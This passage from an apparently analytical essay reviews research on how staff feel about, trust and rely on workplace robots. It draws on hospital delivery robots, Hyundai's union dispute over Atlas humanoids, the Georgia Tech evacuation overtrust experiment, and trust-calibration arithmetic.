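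Almost all 50 studies took place in laboratories. They used 27 types of robot, but only two studies used an industrial robot that a company could buy and put to work. Researchers observed people's behaviour in 70% of the studies, most often by measuring how far people stayed from the robot, and took physiological measurements in 8%. Few of the questionnaires included direct questions about perceived safety or trust. In 44% of the studies, the researchers did not report whether participants had worked with robots before.

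The review supports the general claim that a robot's appearance, speed and direction of approach affect how safe people feel, but it gives little help with choosing these for a particular warehouse. Haney and Liang also excluded two-legged robots, so the review offers no evidence about how comfortable people are beside a humanoid that might fall.

Laboratory visits are also short. In Haney and colleagues' experiment, surprise declined over the 18 trials, which suggests that some discomfort would fade within days on a real site. Other discomfort may grow. A robot that beeps on arrival is no trouble in an hour-long experiment, but a nurse may hear it thousands of times a year. Most participants also have no work for the robot to disrupt. *But where are you going*, an Amazon paper, says that different factors may dominate when people work with robots in industry than in laboratories or public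 places.

### The same robot on different wards

For *Robots in Organizations* (2008), Mutlu and Forlizzi observed a self-directing delivery robot at work in a hospital. Staff in the post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth, made the robot part of their routine and social life. Staff in the medical units resisted it, and it disrupted their work.

The robot was a TUG, a box-like machine that carried drugs between wards, used the lifts on its own and announced its arrival. According to Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post about the research, one worker on the post-natal ward called it "a delight" and another "my buddy". Staff on the oncology ward found it extremely annoying, partly because it could not tell whether it had come at a good time.

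Mutlu and Forlizzi attribute the difference to workflow, which varied between units because their patients differed. Staff in the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions. They thought the robot took more effort than it saved, and it often broke down in their busy, cluttered corridors. Their complaints were about a lack of control rather than being hit, since they could not choose when the robot interrupted them and then had to rescue it.

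The study covers one hospital, and the units differed in many ways, so it can't show how much each cause contributed. It is also 18 years old, and newer robots should get stuck less often. But better navigation would not stop a robot from getting in the way when its scheduled arrival falls in the middle of an emergency.

A behavioural protocol can address some of these problems. The maker could let a ward delay its deliveries or have the robot wait silently outside during the drug round. The operator could name someone to free the robot when it gets stuck, so that the job does not fall to the nearest nurse. These rules would have to differ between wards, because the post-natal staff might want to keep the announcement that the oncology staff resented. Aethon, which makes the TUG, was using the findings to improve the robot, according to *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*, from the University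 of Wisconsin–Madison.

A newer study shows how little experience many nurses have of such robots. For *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026), Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues spent 53 hours watching nursing staff in a large New England hospital, mostly in 2023. They had planned to study both how nurses used robots and what prevented it, but saw so few robots in use that they concentrated on the barriers. They listed 78, including patients' unpredictable behaviour and their differences in language, mobility and understanding. They conclude that robots currently suit background work best, such as fetching supplies.

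Georgadarellis and colleagues also report that earlier research found nurses largely positive about robotic help. This fits the post-natal ward better than the medical units, and much of the optimism may come from nurses who have never had to work round a robot. They cite a trial in which a delivery robot called Moxi made more deliveries over four weeks at one site. That number may be useful to a hospital, but it doesn't show whether the nurses found Moxi a help or a nuisance.

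### Hyundai's union and the Atlas humanoid

Staff can start to worry about their jobs before a robot arrives, and this worry has little to do with how the robot moves. In January 2026, Hyundai Motor Group presented a new version of Atlas, a humanoid from its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and said it would deploy the robots at production sites. Later that month, the carmaker's largest union in South Korea announced that "not a single robot" could enter the production floor without an agreement between labour and management (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai union moves to block humanoid robots on production lines*). The union said it was defending jobs and labour rights.

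Its argument was about cost. Staffing one position around the clock takes three workers, who together cost about 300 million won a year, or just over $200,000. The Korea Herald's *Hyundai Motor’s humanoid push meets labor wall* gives industry estimates of roughly 200 million won to buy an Atlas and 14 million won a year to maintain it. If one robot replaced all three workers, it would save 286 million won a year and pay for itself in about eight months. If it did half of one worker's job, it would save 36 million won a year and take more than five years to pay for itself.

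Experts quoted in the same article think the worse case for the robot is more realistic for now. One robotics researcher expected Atlas to need at least four to five years to become meaningfully usable in factories. Chang Tai-woo, a professor of industrial engineering, thought that replacing skilled workers at scale would probably take decades. These forecasts are uncertain, and they offer limited comfort to younger staff, because a 25-year-old on the line may have four decades of work ahead. A union official said more young members were asking about their future, according to LatestLY's *Humanoid Robots Deployment Will Bring ‘Employment Shocks’* (2026), which drew on Reuters reporting. Hyundai responded that Atlas would take over repetitive, heavy and dangerous tasks and free staff for safer, more valuable ones.

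*Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) reports that 92% of the union's 39,668 members backed a strike in June. The union also wanted higher pay, a bigger bonus and a later retirement age, so the vote doesn't show that 92% of workers fear robots. It also had good reason to state its worries strongly during negotiations. Pearl (2026), in *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*, sees the union's position as less of a revolt than it sounds. He thinks the union took it for granted that robots would replace people and wanted a deal to reduce the harm to workers.

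The strikes lasted 60 hours in total, and Hyundai lost production of about 55,200 vehicles, according to an estimate in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Under the agreement that ended the strikes, Hyundai will share information on new projects with the union. Hyundai and the union will also hold further talks about employment when the company introduces new businesses, according to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor’s South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026).

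Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal* reports that Hyundai also agreed to hire 500 technical workers by 2028, equal to about 1.3% of the union's membership. The terms it lists include no veto over robots, although the union had demanded an agreement before any robot entered the workplace. About 61.5% of those who voted accepted the deal. The vote doesn't show whether the others objected to the terms on robots or to the pay.

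### Whether better rules, or a say in them, ease job worry

Rules about distance, speed and manners can't resolve the Hyundai union's objection, because an Atlas that followed them all would still cost less than three workers if it could do their jobs. Good behaviour may even increase workers' worry about their jobs, since a protocol that lets a humanoid work safely without a fence also lets it do more of what people do. A worker who sees a robot move through a crowded aisle without trouble may feel physically safer but less secure in her job.

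Staff may worry about their jobs even when the robots are clumsy. Rescuing a stuck robot several times a shift gives them extra work, and they may still expect the employer to buy a better one. An employer that wants to reduce this worry has to say what will happen to jobs. It could promise not to dismiss anyone because of the robots for a fixed period, or to retrain staff before their tasks move to a machine. A manager can quickly rewrite a site rule, so staff can rely more on such a promise if it is in an agreement that the employer can't change alone.

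Giving staff a say in the behavioural protocol is more likely to help with control. The nurses on the medical units knew when an interruption was harmful, and the robot's designers evidently did not. The workers in Hamburg chose a manoeuvre that none of the three presets offered. In both cases, the people near the robot knew things that a maker would otherwise have to guess. Staff may ask for a larger gap than the safety limit requires, but they should not be able to vote for a smaller one.

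Having a say in decisions about robots may also ease workers' worries about their jobs, but this probably depends on which decisions are included. Choosing how closely a robot passes gives a worker no influence over whether the company buys 50 more. Being asked only about such details may annoy people who wanted to discuss the purchase. Hyundai's union has secured information and further talks on employment, which address the worry about jobs more directly, but the agreement is too recent to show whether union members feel more secure. Even if they do, the pay rise and the new hires could be the reason.

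The workers who have a say in the rules may also not be the ones who work beside the robot. Hyundai plans to deploy Atlas first in Georgia, from 2028, at a plant The Korea Herald describes as free of union resistance. Chang expects overseas plants to serve as testing grounds, so that the technology is proven before it reaches Korea. He points out that the Korean union fiercely opposed Hyundai's smart factory programme in 2014, and the company now uses those technologies throughout its operations. If Atlas follows the same course, many of the rules for working beside it will be in place before the union negotiates over its own production lines. Agency workers are easy to leave out at any site, because they may be gone before the next meeting.

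A company with several similar warehouses could test the effect of consultation. It could introduce the same robots at all of them, let staff help write the protocol at half, and give everyone the same promise about jobs. It would ask staff separate questions about physical safety, control and job security before the robots arrived and again six months later. Staff might feel more in control but no more secure in their jobs, and a single question about comfort would not show the difference.

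## Trust: how far staff rely on the robot

Trust here means willingness to rely on the robot. A picker shows it when she walks across a robot's path without checking that it is slowing down. Trust differs from comfort and from liking. A worker may feel at ease beside a slow robot and still look twice before crossing, and a nurse may be fond of a delivery robot and still count the drugs it brings. People can also rely on a machine without being fond of it, as most do with lifts.

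Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, and the attitude shapes what the person intends to do. Reliance is the behaviour that follows if circumstances allow. They also quote definitions of trust as a willingness to rely, which is closer to what matters for safety.

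How much staff trust a robot doesn't always match how much they rely on it. A warehouse picker who distrusts a robot may still squeeze past it because there is no other way to her shelf. A technician may trust an automatic mode but not use it because switching it on takes longer than the job. An employer therefore can't learn how staff behave near the robots from a questionnaire about trust, or fully explain that behaviour by watching them.

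### Calibrated trust

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. They use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the machine's abilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

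A worker's trust in a robot can be about right on average but too high in some conditions. Suppose a robot fails to detect one person in 1,000 by day but 50 in 1,000 at night, when half the lights are off. If the night shift is as relaxed around it as the day shift, their trust has what Lee and See call low resolution, because a large change in the robot's ability produces only a small change in trust. Trust can also be more or less specific. A worker with specific trust might rely on the robot to stop for someone standing in an aisle, but not for someone lying under a rack.

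When failures are rare, staff are slow to learn from experience how reliable a robot is. If a robot misses a person in one encounter out of 1,000, and each picker meets it 20 times a shift, about 37% of pickers will work 50 shifts (ten weeks) without the robot ever missing them (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Pickers who always step aside may not notice a miss when it happens. The operator therefore has to tell staff how often the robot misses people, and in what conditions.

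### Why more trust is not always safer

If robots fail to detect a person once in every 1,000 encounters with staff, they will miss someone about ten times in 10,000 encounters. If staff step clear of the robot's path 95% of the time, an average of 0.5 of those ten misses will involve a person who is still in the way. If staff come to trust the robots more and step clear only 50% of the time, the average rises to 5.

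| Robot's missed detections | Staff step clear 95% of the time | Staff step clear 50% of the time | Staff never step clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 encounters | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 per 10,000 encounters | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |

A robot that misses a tenth as many people as its predecessor is no safer if staff trust it more and step clear only half the time instead of 95% of the time. If they stop stepping clear altogether, it hits twice as many people as its predecessor did.

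These figures assume independence, meaning that staff are just as likely to step clear when the robot misses them as when it doesn't. This is doubtful on a real floor. Someone crouching behind a trolley is hard for the robot to see and can't see the robot either. If five of the ten misses involve people in that position, and only 20% of them step clear, four will still be in the robot's way. In the other five misses, 95% of people step clear, which adds an average of 0.25. The total is 4.25 instead of 0.5, although staff still step clear in nearly 95% of all encounters.

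Stepping clear also takes time. At two seconds each, the extra 4,500 steps that careful staff take over 10,000 encounters add up to two and a half hours. If the robot misses once per 1,000 encounters, those steps prevent 4.5 dangerous meetings. That is 33 minutes of stepping clear for each one prevented, which most employers should accept. If it misses once per million, preventing one dangerous meeting takes about 556 hours. The right level of trust depends on how reliable the robot is, so it makes no sense for an employer to simply maximise or minimise trust.

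### What the meta-analyses found

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) pooled the results of earlier studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. They found 29 empirical papers on trust in robots from 1996 to 2010, of which 10 had usable correlations and 11 had usable experiments.

| Factor | Correlation with trust (r) | Effect in experiments (d) |
|---|---|---|
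| All factors together | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| The robot, overall | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| The robot's performance, such as its reliability | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| The robot's attributes, such as its personality or human likeness | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| The environment, such as the task and the team | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| The person | 0.09 | −0.02 |

A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in trust that a factor accounts for, which is about 12% for the robot's performance. The d column gives the gap between two groups' average trust, in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.71 means that the average person in the more trusting group trusts the robot more than about 76% of the other group do.

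Performance is the strongest factor in both columns, but its experimental figure comes from only two experiments. Attributes show almost no link with trust in the correlations and a moderate one in the experiments. Experimenters tend to compare robots that differ sharply, which may explain the gap, though this is a guess. Hancock and colleagues put the low figures for the person down to a shortage of studies, so training and experience may still matter. A later update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, identified significant factors in all three categories, including the human one.

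*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) covers research from 2011 to mid-2020. The team narrowed 5,309 records to 21 studies, partly because many suitable papers left out the figures they needed. With four extreme results excluded, the changes that experimenters tried raised trust by an average of 0.33 standard deviations. The predicted effect in a new study ranges from −0.12 to 0.78, so a change meant to build trust could have no effect or slightly reduce it.

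McKenna and colleagues grouped the studies by what people had at stake. The effect was largest, at 0.49, where people had to rely on a robot without knowing how competent it was, and they conclude that research should concentrate on performance in such situations. But they found no significant difference between the four groups of studies, so the ranking is uncertain. The group most similar to warehouse work, in which people were near a large, heavy robot, had an effect of only 0.13, from three results with a wide margin of error. One of the three came from a comparison of two ways of steering, one of which made the robot's movement legible. Trust differed little between them.

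Performance still looks like the best thing for a maker to improve first. It has the most support in both analyses, and when a robot gains trust by detecting people more reliably, the added trust is justified. A friendlier face might also raise trust, but without making the robot any better at detecting people.

Both analyses depend heavily on what people say. Nearly all the trust scores in the first came from asking people once, after an encounter. Of the 21 studies in the second, nine used only questions, nine used questions and recorded behaviour, and three recorded only behaviour. Hancock and colleagues point out that people who say they trust a robot don't always act accordingly.

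### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports the best-known experiment on overtrust, which looked at behaviour. Paul Robinette conducted it as part of his doctoral work at Georgia Tech. A brightly coloured guide robot led each participant to a conference room. While the participant filled in a survey there, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot was waiting, lit by red LEDs. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, it pointed them to an exit at the back of the building and away from the doorway they had come in through, which had exit signs.

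All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it guide badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those people not to follow it.

The researchers then tried other kinds of failure. For some participants, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter said it was broken. For others, it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Only the errors during the emergency made people question its directions, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016). Counting the earlier trials as well, 37 of 42 people followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit, according to R&D World. That total means 11 of the 16 people in the extra trials followed it.

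The experiment measured reliance, and people may rely on a robot for reasons other than trust, so it does not show that people will follow a robot anywhere. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several reasons the researchers suggested. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought that following was part of the experiment. Most were college students, according to TechRadar's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots*, and they may trust technology more than other people do.

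Simulated emergencies on a computer gave almost the opposite result. Across experiments with more than 1,000 participants, most people followed a guide robot at first, but after it made a single mistake, most would not follow it in a later emergency. When a crowd of animated figures ran a different way and the robot gave no explanation, about 78% of participants followed the crowd instead of the robot.

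The two sets of results may differ because smoke and a real alarm give people less time to think, or because it is awkward to walk away from a robot standing in front of you. Either way, a questionnaire or a computer simulation could badly underestimate how readily people will follow a robot in a building. The physical experiment is closer to the situation of a hospital visitor who doesn't know the exits than to that of a warehouse picker who passes them every day.

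The finding that an earlier failure didn't protect people is useful to operators. An operator who keeps a faulty robot running, assuming everyone knows about the fault, is relying on people to remember it when they need to. It would be safer to take the robot out of service. Ayanna Howard, a Georgia Tech professor quoted by the World Economic Forum, wants designers to make sure robots "mitigate that trust when trust is detrimental to the human".

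### Does obedience earn trust?

Makers might expect people to trust a robot most if it always does as it is told, and there is some evidence for this. McKenna and colleagues report earlier research in which people considered autonomous robots more threatening and less trustworthy than non-autonomous ones, though this also depended on whether the setting suited the robot. If a robot can disregard an order, people also have to wonder whether it will obey.

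However, whether obedience makes a robot more trustworthy depends on the order and on whose trust is in question. When a supervisor tells a humanoid to push a pallet and a technician is kneeling behind it, the supervisor may find an obedient robot more dependable, but the technician has good reason to want one that refuses. He should trust the robot less if he learns that it will push whenever the supervisor tells it to. An order to stop is different because obeying it protects everyone on the floor, and nobody should trust a robot that has ever ignored one.

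So people can consistently fear a robot that is able to refuse and still want it to refuse a harmful order. When they hear that a robot can disobey, they probably imagine it ignoring them, but when they hear about the technician, they imagine being in his place. An operator can reduce the fear by limiting when the robot can refuse and telling staff exactly what the limits are. The robot would never refuse to stop, and it would refuse a task only on stated grounds, such as a person in the way.

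Whether staff come to respect those refusals depends on how often the robot is right. If ten of 10,000 orders would endanger someone, a robot that refuses nine of those ten but also wrongly refuses 1% of the safe orders will refuse about 109 times and be right nine times. A supervisor who has seen about 11 mistaken refusals for every correct one will learn to override them, and will probably override a correct one. If the robot wrongly refused only one safe order in 10,000, about nine in ten of its refusals would be right. Hancock and colleagues found little research on robots' false alarms, which is a serious gap for anyone designing a robot that can refuse orders.

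Wording also affects how people take a refusal, but no single tone suits everybody. Lee and See describe research in which dominant people preferred a computer that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", and submissive people preferred "Perhaps you should do this". Those were suggestions from a computer, so they are only weak evidence about refusals from a robot. In the pallet case, a tactful "perhaps" could lead the supervisor to treat the technician's safety as a matter of opinion. The blunt "Somebody is behind the pallet" gives her the fact she needs. The robot can be gentle when little is at stake, such as when it refuses a request to carry a visitor's suitcase.

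### After a mistake

The timing and severity of a robot's mistake affect how much trust people lose. In an experiment where 154 people took part in an interactive story about a virtual robot, trust fell more when the robot's errors came early and had severe consequences. Pagliarani and colleagues cite other research in which errors near the end of an encounter particularly affected trust. Both findings could be true, since an early error comes before the robot has built up a good record, and a late one is fresh in people's memory when a researcher asks about trust.

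A simple formula shows why early errors are expensive even for someone who is perfectly fair-minded. If a worker knows nothing about a robot beforehand, a standard estimate of its reliability is:

reliability = (successes + 1) / (encounters + 2)

If the robot first fails on the fifth encounter, the estimated chance that the next one succeeds is 5/7, or 71%, compared with 100/102, or 98%, if it first fails on the hundredth. After the early failure, the robot needs 93 more encounters without a fault to reach 98%. With three failures, it would need 198 encounters in total, because each further failure adds 50 to the number required. People also give more weight to a failure that hurts someone, but the formula counts all failures equally.

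An apology doesn't improve the robot's record. It may usefully show that the robot has detected its own fault, but a recorded "sorry" after every hard stop will soon mean nothing. An explanation can be more useful, because staff learn from it which situations to worry about. If the robot braked late because its scanner was dirty, a picker who knows this can keep trusting robots with clean scanners and has a reason to report dirty ones. But a false or vague explanation will make her cautious about the wrong things.

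A promise that a failure won't happen again is credible only to the extent that something has been changed to prevent it. The promise should come from the operator, who can replace the scanner or lower the speed limit and let staff check that this has been done. If the same failure recurs, staff have reason to be wary of both the robot and the operator's promises. After repeated failures, it is sensible to withdraw the robot and fix it, and to accept that trust will return slowly.

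Words can change how people rate a robot. In one of the experiments that McKenna and colleagues analysed, people playing a railway game trusted a robot more if its comments showed vulnerability than if they were neutral. The effect, 0.81 standard deviations, was larger than the average effect for performance. This is harmless in a game, but a warehouse robot that regained trust by talking could make the floor more dangerous. If nobody has fixed the fault behind a near miss, and a charming apology cuts how often staff step clear from 95% to 50%, someone will be in the way ten times as often when the fault recurs.

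Makers should therefore not always try to restore the trust a robot loses after a mistake. If the robot is unreliable, staff are right to be wary of it. A maker testing an apology or an explanation should measure whether people afterwards rely on the robot in the situations it handles well and avoid relying on it in others. Trust scores alone are not enough, because they can also rise when the apology or explanation deceives people.

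### Proposals from 2026

Two recent papers propose ways to match trust to what robots can do, but neither has tested its proposal on workers. Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish trust, which belongs to the person, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the robot and depends on where it works. They want designers to maximise trustworthiness for bystanders as well as users. They also propose counting how often people intervene or pull back from a robot, in addition to recording what people say about it. They suggest that one unexplained lunge may outweigh many ordinary trials.

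This is a sensible aim, and an operator could start counting interventions now. But the counts need careful interpretation, because staff may stop intervening either when the robot improves or when they no longer pay attention to it.

Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, uses "trust" for something else, a humanoid's confidence in its own safety. The robot watches for warning signs, such as a slipping foot or a sudden twist of its torso, and estimates the probability of an accident:

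P = (1 − e^(−cq)) / (1 + e^(−a(m − b)))

- m is the number of different kinds of warning sign.
- q is how often signs have occurred within a short period.
- a, b and c are settings that determine how quickly the estimate rises.

Trust is then 1 − P, and the robot moves more cautiously as trust falls. With the illustrative values a = 2, b = 2 and c = 1, a single sign gives P = 0.08, so trust is 0.92. Two signs of different kinds lower trust to 0.57, and three lower it to 0.16.

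Wen based the warning signs on 126 events from research papers, industrial reports and online videos. In about 73% of the accidents, at least two signs overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers up to 2.4 metres in that time, so the warning would mostly help the robot react, not the person. The demonstration was a simulation of a humanoid falling onto someone. Videos and reports also don't show how often the same signs occur without an accident, so P is not yet proven to be a real probability.

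Seeing how confident the robot is could still help staff judge how far to rely on it. A light might show that a humanoid has switched to a cautious mode because the floor is slippery or its camera view is poor, and staff could give it more room. Researchers would have to test whether people notice the light and whether they become careless when it is off. The light would also stay off when the robot is confident but wrong, which is when staff most need a warning.

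### From students to workers

Most of the participants in these studies did not work alongside robots. Those in the evacuation study were mainly students, some of the simulated evacuations used people recruited online for a few dollars, and many of the experiments in the second meta-analysis were games or conversations. The finding that a robot's performance affects trust probably applies to workplaces too, because it appears across many kinds of robot and task, but the sizes of the effects may differ.

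A picker who stops trusting a robot can't ignore it as online participants can, because it will still be in her aisle the next day. She is more likely to take wide detours around it, press its stop button needlessly or refuse to send it work. Hancock and colleagues mention an armed military robot that was ready for use in Iraq but never saw action, because its unexpected movements had made soldiers unwilling to trust it. A warehouse robot that staff distrusted this much would go unused, and they would carry the totes themselves.

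In a warehouse with reliable robots, overtrust probably develops as staff become less vigilant over months in which nothing goes wrong. Researchers can't observe this gradual change in a single laboratory visit, although they can see how trust collapses after an error.

Lee and See include reputation and gossip among the things that shape people's beliefs about a machine. If 30 staff each meet a robot 20 times a shift, they have 600 encounters per shift. At one miss per 1,000 encounters, the group will see a miss about every 1.7 shifts on average, while a single picker would see one every 50. Staff who report misses and hear about each other's can therefore learn a robot's weaknesses far faster than any of them could alone. Gossip already spreads some of this information, but dramatic stories spread more easily, and agency workers may never hear any of it.

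An operator can check whether its staff's trust matches the robots' reliability by recording how often staff step clear of the robots in different conditions and comparing this with how often the robots fail to detect people in those conditions. If the robots fail to detect far more people at night, but the night shift steps clear no more often than the day shift, the night shift needs a warning, better lighting or slower robots, regardless of how its staff answer a survey about trust.
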